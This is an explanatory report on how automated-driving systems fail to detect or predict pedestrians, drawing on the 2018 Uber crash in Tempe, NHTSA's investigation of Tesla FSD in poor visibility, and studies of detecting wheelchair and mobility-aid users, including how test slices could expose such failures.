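At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her in the dark 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software misjudged where she was going. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and in a supporting technical document, the *Vehicle Automation Report*.

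The road was dry and lit by street lamps. Herzberg was crossing from the central median, about 380 feet (116 metres) from the nearest crosswalk. A brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath, although signs there directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk.

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system, including lidar, radar and cameras. A human operator sat in the driver's seat as a backup. Uber allowed the system to drive only on routes the company had mapped, at up to 45 mph and not in heavy rain or snow, but at any time of day. The crash therefore happened within the system's operational design domain.

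### Labels, goals and tracking history

The system labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. The label determined the goal that the system assigned to the object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. The system predicted each object's path from its goal and its tracking history, the record of its earlier positions.

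The system assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk, because its design made no provision for people crossing elsewhere. It could still work out a pedestrian's crossing path from their speed and direction, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

Whenever the system changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's tracking history and treated the object as new. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the system usually predicted at first that the object would stay where it was. The table follows the NTSB's timeline of the crash.

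| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
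| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer possible; withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

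The car began to slow before the alarm only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to pass Herzberg on the right, which would have made sense if she had been standing still, but she was walking towards that side.

Losing the tracking history does not fully explain the wrong predictions. The system labelled her a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, which gave it about a second of uninterrupted history. She must have walked more than a metre sideways in that time, yet the timeline shows no change in the predicted path along the left lane. The goal attached to the bicycle label apparently outweighed her sideways movement. Keeping the history through label changes would have helped, but the system also needed to allow for someone crossing there.

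### Why the car did not brake

Uber had limited the system's braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, which could change by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the system classed the situation as an emergency and withheld braking for one second. During this delay, which Uber called "action suppression", the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

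Uber introduced the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the system would brake up to its limits if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have reduced the force of the impact.

The limits determine how early the system needed to predict Herzberg's path. If $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ the greatest deceleration and $j$ the greatest rate at which deceleration can build up, full braking takes $t_1 = a/j = 1.4$ seconds to develop, and the stopping distance is

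$$d = v t_1 - \frac{j t_1^3}{6} + \frac{\left(v - \tfrac{1}{2} j t_1^2\right)^2}{2a}$$

At 44 mph (19.7 metres per second), the car needed about 41 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds at a steady speed. When the system predicted that the "bicycle" would continue along the left lane, 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was still about 48 metres away. A correct prediction at that moment would have left enough room to stop.

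At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was only about 22 metres from Herzberg. If the system had begun braking then, without the one-second delay but within the same braking limits, the car would probably have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The delay made the crash worse, but the braking limits and the four seconds of wrong predictions did more to make it unavoidable for the system.

The XC90 also came from the factory with City Safety, Volvo's automatic emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's installation disabled it whenever the automated driving system was in control. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

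Volvo later simulated how its City Safety system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. City Safety braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's system had detected the emergency. In 17 variations the car missed her because braking gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates City Safety's performance, but in a British track test that replicated the crash, a standard XC90 also avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

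The NTSB accepted that briefly withholding a manoeuvre could be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. It criticised Uber for combining this delay with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable, and for disabling City Safety without replacing all its functions.

### Image slices and scenario slices

If Uber had tested the system on a slice of individual night-time images or lidar scans of people pushing bicycles, and the results had resembled those from the crash, the slice would have given a useful warning that the system classified such people as vehicles, bicycles or unknown objects, and seldom or never as pedestrians. But it could not have shown that the system expected a person crossing the road to stand still or move along a lane, because a single image or scan has no tracking history to lose and no later position to compare with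 a predicted path.

The result would also have depended heavily on the scoring rule. The system registered an object at Herzberg's position from 5.6 seconds before impact until the car hit her, so recall would have been almost perfect if the test accepted any label and zero if it required "pedestrian". The system applied the bicycle label, which was correct for part of what the sensors detected, for about 2.3 of the 5.6 seconds, but the label still led to a wrong prediction for nearly half of that time.

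Annotators working only from the car's forward-facing camera recordings could not have marked Herzberg until about two seconds before impact, when she first becomes visible. Radar and lidar had both detected her more than three seconds earlier. The road was also brighter than it appears in the recordings. In a police re-enactment at the same time of night, an officer driving the car could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

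To expose the failed prediction, a tester would need a scenario slice, which is a set of whole sequences that share a stated condition and are scored on what the system predicts and does over time. Here the condition would be a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. The test could require the system to predict, while the car can still stop, that the person will enter its lane. At 44 mph and under Uber's braking limits, the system would have to predict this at least 41 metres away. In the crash sequence it first did so at about 22 metres, so it would have failed the requirement.

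Each part of the condition matters. The system might have passed a test with a person who had no bicycle, if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian and predicted their path from their movement. It might also have passed one with a person pushing a bicycle over a crosswalk. Separate test slices for night, bicycles and crossings away from crosswalks could all have produced good average results without including any case that combined the three.

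The record is less clear on how the system treated ordinary pedestrians away from crosswalks. *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, published in IEEE Spectrum shortly before the Board met, reported that the system could label people as pedestrians only near a crosswalk. If so, even single images of people elsewhere on the road would have revealed a complete failure. One passage in NTSB's final report can be read the same way, but the report's analysis describes a system that could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks and only failed to assign them a goal of crossing there. NTSB also describes a design that allowed for a crossing path for people consistently labelled as pedestrians, which supports the second reading.

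Reviewers of the specification could have found the missing provision before any test, as with the missing categories of road user described earlier. Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. Its operators practised for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, and told investigators they routinely met such pedestrians on the road. In addition, a sequence test would have measured how late the system recognised the danger.

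Uber's road testing had not exposed the problem. Its test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, mostly other vehicles hitting the test cars, and none in which a test car hit a pedestrian. This failure can't appear on a trip when no one crosses the road, and an attentive operator who brakes for a pedestrian prevents the collision that would have exposed it. When an operator does brake, developers can still check for the failure by replaying the recorded sensor data and scoring the system's predictions as if the operator had not intervened.

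Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version correctly labelled Herzberg at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before impact. The replay shows that a sequence test can distinguish between two versions of a system. The result is weaker evidence that the new version was safe, because Uber had changed the software after studying this crash and reported the result itself. Volvo's 20 variations were closer to a scenario slice, although each simulated pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

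### The operator, Uber and Arizona

NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash, rather than the software. It attributed this failure to her phone, which was streaming a television programme and had distracted her throughout the trip. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds.

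According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Toxicology tests found a high level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood, and the NTSB listed her crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired as a contributing factor.

The operator's inattention was also a foreseeable result of the way Uber ran its tests. People watch an automated system less closely as it becomes more reliable, an effect known as automation complacency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber originally put two people in each car, but in autumn 2017 it switched to one, who had to both watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet.

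Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber's testing unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB concluded that this poor safety culture contributed to the crash.

State oversight would not have uncovered these weaknesses. Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission to test a car with a person on board, and Uber had not submitted a safety plan to the state. According to IEEE Spectrum, a committee the governor set up in 2015 to oversee self-driving cars met only twice, and state bodies collected no information from developers to monitor safety.

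The crash had several contributing causes, which limits how much a better test slice alone could have achieved. Uber relied on the operator to handle hazards that the software could not. A failed sequence test would have prevented the crash only if Uber had then changed the software, stopped driving at night or made sure its operators were watching the road.

### Changes and recommendations

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The NTSB technical document describes changes to each part of the system that had failed. The updated software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian intended to cross outside a crosswalk.

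Uber also removed the one-second delay and allowed the system to brake even when this could only lessen an impact. It raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, so the car could reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared in about a third of a second instead of 1.4 seconds. Uber reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms, but its cars were travelling at little more than half their former maximum speed. Uber kept City Safety on during tests after changing the frequency of its own radars and working with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands.

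Each car again carried two people, and a new camera alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber set up a separate safety department and began to build a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. NTSB recommended that Uber complete the system. Another developer later acquired the Uber unit, and NTSB closed the recommendation in April 2024, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

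NTSB made five other recommendations. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, to require safety self-assessments, which were voluntary at the time, from everyone testing an automated driving system on public roads, and to evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, to encourage other states to do the same. In 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* still described a variety of state approaches, with limited guidance from NHTSA.

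None of the recommendations specified a test of how well a system detects people or predicts their paths. The NTSB wrote that a standard measure of perception would be difficult to develop, and it wanted regulators to judge a developer's safeguards as a whole.

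## Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Uber's test car had radar and lidar as well as cameras, but Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. Since 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes in which FSD was engaged and visibility was poor. Its findings are preliminary, and most of the crashes did not involve pedestrians.

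### From four crashes to nine

On 28 November 2023, a 2021 Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, as Krisher reported in *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024). Carmakers must report such crashes to NHTSA under a standing order, and Tesla reported this one seven months later, on 27 June 2024.

NHTSA opened a Preliminary Evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, but does not specify which of these the car in Rimrock encountered. On 18 March 2026, the agency replaced the evaluation with an Engineering Analysis, EA26002, which Just Auto says is necessary before NHTSA can pursue a recall. The table compares the two stages, using the 2024 document and the notice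 that opened the second, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9, with 6 more incidents to analyse |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Suspected defect | Failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility | Failure to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver |

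NHTSA narrowed the suspected defect between the two stages. In 2024, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Krisher that the agency was finally examining whether Tesla's system could detect hazards, after an earlier investigation that had placed the responsibility on drivers. The Engineering Analysis focuses on whether the car recognises that its cameras are impaired and warns the driver in time.

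The person killed in Rimrock is the only pedestrian NHTSA mentions. In the other crashes it found in Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These crashes are only indirect evidence about pedestrians. However, a camera image too poor to show a car is unlikely to show a person at the same distance, because a person is smaller.

### How low sun blinds a camera

Sunny weather includes a failure condition of its own. A camera sensor counts the light that reaches each pixel during an exposure, up to a maximum. Beyond that maximum the pixel is saturated, and more light makes no difference to the reading. When the sun is low and ahead of the car, its light also scatters off dirt on the glass and off surfaces inside the lens. This adds a veil of light even to parts of the image well away from the sun. If $B$ is the light from the background, $P$ the light from a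 darker person in front of it and $V$ the veil, the contrast between them is

$$C = \frac{B - P}{B + V}$$

Suppose a pixel can count up to 10,000 photons, and in one exposure it receives 1,000 from the background or 500 from the person. Without a veil, the contrast is 50%. A veil that adds 10,000 photons to each pixel saturates them all, so they give the same reading and the person disappears. The camera can cut the exposure to a tenth, which lowers the readings to 1,100 and 1,050, but the contrast is then less than 5%.

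Random variation in the light makes this worse. A reading of $n$ photons typically varies by about $\sqrt{n}$, or 33 for a reading of 1,100. With glare, the difference between person and background is only about 1.5 times the random variation, compared with 16 times without glare. A detector combines many pixels, so it may still find a person close to the car, but it is more likely to miss distant people, who cover few pixels.

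Fog and dust also add scattered light and block some of the light from the person. Both effects increase with distance, so fog hides distant people first.

NHTSA's investigation does not cover every condition that is hard for a camera. In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear. A footnote says that wipers and headlights may clear general rain and darkness, and that exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. Yet darkness was the worst condition for the camera detectors in the research described earlier.

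Glare is also easy to overlook in a test set. BDD100K has no weather label for it, so an image taken straight into a low sun would normally count as "clear". A tester could find candidates for a glare slice without new labels by calculating the sun's position from the date, time and place of each recording. They could select images in which the sun was low and almost straight ahead, then discard those in which clouds or buildings hid it.

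### Late warnings and missing warnings

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Chief executive Elon Musk wrote at the time that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. As part of the change, Tesla introduced a degradation detection system through a software update. The system is supposed to detect impaired visibility and warn the driver to take control, the Washington Examiner reported in *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature* (2026).

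In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, according to the summary that closed the first stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In its July letter, the agency added that the drivers may not have known that FSD had encountered conditions it could not handle, or that they were responsible for intervening.

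A simple calculation shows how early a warning has to come. If a driver needs a time $T$ to take over and the car then brakes at a deceleration $a$ from speed $v$, the warning must come at least

$$t = T + \frac{v}{2a}$$

before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. At 65 mph (29 metres per second), with two seconds to take over and braking at 7 metres per second squared, that is about 4.1 seconds, or 120 metres. In fog, a pedestrian 120 metres away may not be visible at all. The monitor therefore can't wait until there is a hazard in the image, and has to warn that visibility is too poor for the car's speed. If fog limited detection to 50 metres, the same driver could stop in time only from about 35 mph or less.

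In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the distances needed in such a calculation: the maximum at which FSD can detect an object and the maximum at which it can classify one, in clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where Tesla has the data, it must also state the fog density or visibility range for each figure. The agency also wants to know how long the monitor takes to recognise a condition and how long it then takes to alert the driver.

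In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. A driver looking away from the screen could easily miss a silent yellow message.

### Tesla's reply and the photon-counting claim

Krisher noted that Tesla has repeatedly said FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. Tesla did not immediately respond to Newsday's request for comment on the March 2026 upgrade. NHTSA's summaries are the main source for Tesla's technical answers.

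Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Rimrock death. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. The effect might have been only an earlier alert, so by Tesla's analysis the update could have prevented at most three incidents. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, and it had concerns about both the original monitor and the updated one.

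Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a breakthrough it called "direct photon counting" had eliminated the loss of camera performance in glare. The phrase probably means that FSD's neural network receives the camera sensor's raw readings instead of an image already processed for display.

Using raw readings might reduce the effect of glare considerably. Ordinary image processing compresses the range of brightness and can erase a small difference, such as the one between 1,100 and 1,050 photons, that a network might still use if it received the original numbers. But the network could not recover a person from saturated pixels or remove the random variation that the veil of light adds, so a claim to have eliminated the effect of glare would need strong evidence.

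No independent test of the claim appears to be public. In July 2026, NHTSA was still asking Tesla for a technical description of photon counting, its own test results and a list of the cars and software versions with the feature. It also asked whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash, and whether Tesla had adjusted the monitor's thresholds because of it. The last question matters for safety because if Tesla made the monitor less sensitive to glare, believing the cameras could now handle it, drivers would get fewer warnings even if that belief was wrong.

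In the same letter, NHTSA asks for material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted during the first stage. The agency considers the document relevant to the monitor's design and to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras. The letter does not describe the document's contents, and the title alone does not show that Tesla thought removing radar was a mistake.

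Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. In its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those about photon counting, the radar document and the details of each crash. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash in mid-October, still described the case as an engineering analysis. By early December, NHTSA had apparently neither closed the investigation nor obtained a recall over this suspected defect.

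Tesla has since released version 15 of FSD, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for*. The nine crashes involved older software, so they cannot show how well the current version works in glare or fog.

### Testing the monitor on poor visibility

A monitor designed to recognise poor visibility can fail in the same conditions as the detector it backs up, and an average score can hide its failures just as it can hide the detector's. If visibility is poor for 1% of driving time, a monitor that never warns the driver is right 99% of the time. The developer needs to measure, separately for glare, fog and dust, how often the monitor gives a warning early enough for the driver to act. The developer also needs to count false alarms in good visibility, because drivers who get many of them may learn to ignore the alert.

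The detector and the monitor also need to be tested together, because they use the same cameras and the same scenes may defeat both. Suppose that in glare the detector misses 10% of pedestrians and the monitor fails to warn the driver in 10% of cases. If the failures were independent, the car would miss a pedestrian without warning the driver in 1% of cases. In the worst case, the monitor fails every time the detector does, and the figure is 10%. The tester therefore has to measure how often the monitor warns the driver in scenes where the detector misses someone.

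NHTSA has asked Tesla for much of the information needed for such an assessment. For two versions of the monitor, which Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", the company must give the size of the training, validation and test datasets and the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in each. It must also report how often the monitor warned correctly, gave a false alarm, missed a warning or correctly gave no warning. NHTSA's letter does not explicitly require Tesla to separate these counts by condition, so Tesla could provide totals that hide a weakness in glare.

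NHTSA also asks about "regressions", a measure that appears often in Tesla's internal documents about the monitor. The agency wants the current definition and any earlier ones, since a changed definition could make one software version look better than another even if they performed the same.

The choice of test slices depends on the conditions in which Tesla says FSD can work. Musk has written that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight, and Tesla has claimed that FSD can drive in whiteouts. NHTSA has asked whether these statements match what the system can do. A developer that makes such claims cannot reasonably exclude fog or glare from the tests on the grounds that they fall outside the operational design domain.

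A monitor trained on examples of fog, glare and dust may also miss a type of obstruction absent from its training data. Detectors of unfamiliar input try to address this problem more generally.

### Crashes that Tesla could not reliably count

Crashes on the road could reveal what the tests missed, but only if the developer can find them in its records. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from consistently identifying and analysing crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes these limits could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it examined, so the true number of crashes may be higher than the nine it has identified.

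The count also depends on the definition of a relevant crash. NHTSA's letter covers crashes in which the car registered poor visibility, as well as those where a later assessment or a customer's complaint points to it. Without the second group, Tesla would leave out crashes in which the monitor had failed completely. FSD must have been engaged at some point between 15 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, so a crash still counts if the driver took over at the last moment.

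Even with a complete count of crashes, a crash rate would require the number of miles driven with FSD in glare, fog or dust, and a comparable figure for human drivers in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage from July 2024 onward by driving mode, but not by visibility, and the Rimrock crash happened before that period. The number of crashes could also rise because more people use the system. Tesla reported 1.1 million active FSD customers at the end of 2025 and 1.74 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Teslarati.

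Outside researchers have even less information. Popa reported in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (2026) that Tesla redacted the reasons it gave for two fatal crashes in which its cars had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Hill and Parkinson found in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn. Neither report specifically concerns glare or fog, but the same redactions would make it difficult for an independent researcher to identify crashes in those conditions and check Tesla's count.

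## Wheelchair users and others with mobility aids

A pedestrian detector may miss a wheelchair user even in clear daylight, without the glare or fog that can hide any pedestrian. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022), a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund in the United States, describes a researcher who tested a model with images of a friend who propels herself backwards in her wheelchair with her feet. The model did not recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should continue through the intersection, where it would have hit her.

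The researcher was almost certainly Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. Moura's references include a 2018 essay by her, and her *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017) describes a friend, whom she calls Adam, who pushes himself backwards in his wheelchair. Adam has cerebral palsy, and this is his most efficient way to get around independently. He moves faster than most pedestrians, cranes his neck to look behind him and follows a path that can seem erratic. At intersections, well-meaning strangers may grab his wheelchair, turn it round and push him back onto the sidewalk.

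Moura calls the example anecdotal evidence. It has no published protocol, and Moura does not give the model's name, its training data or the number of images. The two texts differ on whether the friend is a man or a woman, so the details may have changed in the retelling, or Treviranus may have had two friends in mind. Treviranus's 2017 article warns about what could happen and does not report a test.

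The example also lacks a comparison, so the result could be due to the wheelchair, the backward travel or a generally poor model. A tester could separate these causes by recording four people on the same path in the same light: two walking and two in wheelchairs, with one of each pair moving forwards and the other backwards.

### Missing, mislabelling and mispredicting

A driving system can fail a wheelchair user by not detecting them, mislabeling them, or mispredicting their movement. The researcher Gavrila drew similar distinctions in an interview with Communications of the ACM, saying that a vehicle first has to locate a road user and then work out what kind it is. He said earlier self-driving vehicles treated pedestrians as moving dots, and his group needed three years to build a system that could predict what a pedestrian was likely to do.

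Moura's account doesn't specify which of these failures occurred. "Failed to recognize her as a person" could mean that the model detected nothing, or that it detected her but classified her as another kind of object. The difference matters because a car can still brake for an unidentified object in its path, although Uber's system failed to do so in Tempe.

Software that assumes people move in the direction they face will mispredict the path of someone travelling backwards. If that person is approaching the car's lane at 2 metres per second, the software's prediction for two seconds later will place them 4 metres further from the lane, when they will actually be 4 metres closer. The prediction is wrong by 8 metres, about the width of two lanes. Software that stored the person's last few positions and predicted from them would get the direction right.

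Adding wheelchair users to the training data should help a detector recognise them as people, but it may not correct this prediction error. Most wheelchair users travel in the direction they face. If the added examples all show this, a network could become more confident that someone facing away from the road is leaving it. The training data would need recordings of people who move in unusual ways, or the software would need to give more weight to observed movement than to body position.

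Treviranus traces the problem to data cleaning. Developers often remove outliers as noise, and people with disabilities are more likely to be outliers. She proposed a "race to the edge", in which universities and colleges would write secret tests of unusual cases for machine-learning developers, starting in October 2017. Keeping the tests secret would make it harder for developers to adjust a model to the test cases alone.

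### How a wheelchair affects detection

A seated person is shorter than a standing one, and so covers fewer pixels at the same distance. For a simple camera, a person's height in the image is

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

where $H$ is the person's real height, $Z$ is their distance from the camera and $f$ is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a standing person 1.7 metres tall is 50 pixels high at 34 metres. Someone whose head is 1.3 metres above the ground when seated does not reach that size until they are 26 metres away. A car at 30 mph covers the difference in 0.6 seconds.

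The "Reasonable" benchmark subset excludes people less than 50 pixels high. With this camera, missing a standing person at 30 metres would count towards the headline score, but missing a wheelchair user at the same distance would not.

A parked car 1.5 metres high may also hide a wheelchair user completely while leaving a standing person's head visible. The chair can cover the legs, which a detector may rely on to recognise a pedestrian, and bags or someone pushing the chair can change the outline further.

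Labelling rules can cause a correct detection to be scored as a miss. Seen from the side, a wheelchair user and the person pushing them might together fill a box 1.8 metres wide and 1.7 metres high, while the user and the chair fill one 1.1 metres wide and 1.3 metres high. The smaller box has 47% of the area of the larger one. If the annotators box the wheelchair user separately but the detector draws one box around both people, the overlap is below the usual 50% requirement, and the wheelchair user is counted as missed.

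Moura argues that failures to recognise disabled people result from software design decisions, not from any inherent difficulty in identifying them. This is partly right, because developers choose the training data, the labels and the measure of success. But a person who is smaller in the image or hidden behind a parked car is harder for a camera to detect regardless of those choices. Developers can still respond by using a sharper camera, mounting it higher or making the car slow down when passing parked cars.

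### Wheelchair labels in driving datasets

Fernández Llorca and colleagues found few wheelchair users among more than 90,000 labelled people, which makes it difficult to measure any of these effects on ordinary driving data. If one pedestrian in a thousand used a wheelchair, a tester would have to look through about 100,000 pedestrians to find 100 wheelchair users.

Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) note in *PMMA* that datasets filmed from cars, such as KITTI, Cityscapes and the Waymo Open Dataset, use broad categories that do not separate people with mobility aids from other pedestrians. These datasets may include some wheelchair users, but nobody can calculate a detector's recall for them until an annotator has identified them.

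The nuScenes dataset has a separate label for wheelchair users, but its detection task leaves out that class, so the published score does not measure how often a detector misses them. Researchers could use the existing labels to score detectors on this class separately, although the small number of examples would limit the precision of the result.

### Results from web photographs

Because images of people with mobility aids are scarce, one option is to search for them specifically. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (Sharma, Hade and Tian, 2022) introduces the BG Vulnerable Pedestrian dataset, which contains 2,000 public-domain photographs from the internet, with 5,932 boxes drawn around people. Its "With Disability" class has 942 boxes and covers people of any age with wheelchairs, walkers, mobility scooters, crutches or canes.

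They trained five detectors on 1,405 of the images and tested them on 196. The table gives average precision for each class, averaged over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, a stricter measure than mAP50.

| Detector | With disability | Children | Older people | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 0.647 | 0.500 | 0.293 | 0.365 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.637 | 0.519 | 0.389 | 0.397 |
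| YOLOv4 | 0.630 | 0.536 | 0.476 | 0.449 |
| YOLOv5-s | 0.614 | 0.512 | 0.388 | 0.404 |
| YOLOX-s | 0.680 | 0.564 | 0.524 | 0.478 |

All five detectors did best on people with disabilities, which seems to contradict the concern about wheelchair users. The likely explanation is that people with disabilities account for about 16% of the boxes in this dataset, so the detectors had many training examples. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that wheelchairs and canes have regular shapes that help a detector. A mobility aid may therefore make a person easier to recognise once the detector has learned what the aid looks like.

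The scores depend on whether a detector named the right class as well as whether it found the person, so they do not show that the detectors missed fewer people with disabilities than other people. The boundary between the other classes was often unclear, and the first author judged from each photograph whether someone looked 50 or older. A detector that found a 52-year-old but called them "non-vulnerable" lost credit, though this mistake would make little difference to whether a car braked.

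The test was also easier than a street in some respects. Annotators left out people in the background who were too small to categorise, so the results provide little evidence of how well the detectors find distant wheelchair users. The test images probably contain only about 90 people with disabilities, judging by their share of the whole dataset. When the background was dark, all the detectors did poorly and often missed pedestrians of every class.

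### Staged scenes in Montreal

Liu and colleagues wanted to distinguish between mobility aids, so they staged their own scenes. PMMA, the Polytechnique Montréal Mobility Aids dataset, contains more than 28,000 labelled images from three recordings made on one partly cloudy day. A camera on a four-metre pole filmed graduate students, none of whom normally used a mobility aid, moving around a car park with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. The students changed aids during each session.

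The researchers fine-tuned seven COCO-pretrained detectors on PMMA and tested them on 5,156 images. The table gives average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5 for the three detectors they rated best.

| Category | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian without an aid | 66.2 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Cane user | 16.2 | 16.6 | 26.0 |
| Walker user, walking | 46.9 | 71.6 | 33.1 |
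| Walker user, resting | 79.5 | 77.7 | 73.1 |
| Person in a self-propelled wheelchair | 88.9 | 86.4 | 87.7 |
| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 39.5 | 61.3 | 55.8 |
| Wheelchair user and pusher, as a group | 98.3 | 97.1 | 94.8 |
| Pusher in that group | 92.3 | 95.9 | 89.8 |
| Wheelchair user in that group | 97.6 | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| Average | 69.5 | 73.9 | 68.4 |

The detectors again scored higher on wheelchair users than on pedestrians without an aid. They scored far lower on cane users than on any other group, a gap hidden by the average of about 70. The better detector also depends on the category. YOLOX did slightly better than Faster R-CNN on people in self-propelled wheelchairs but much worse on people using a walker.

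Liu and colleagues report that the detectors often confused cane users with pedestrians who had no aid, because a cane is thin and hard to see. YOLOX's score of 16.2 for cane users therefore does not mean that it failed to find most of them. The detectors also confused wheelchair users with walker users.

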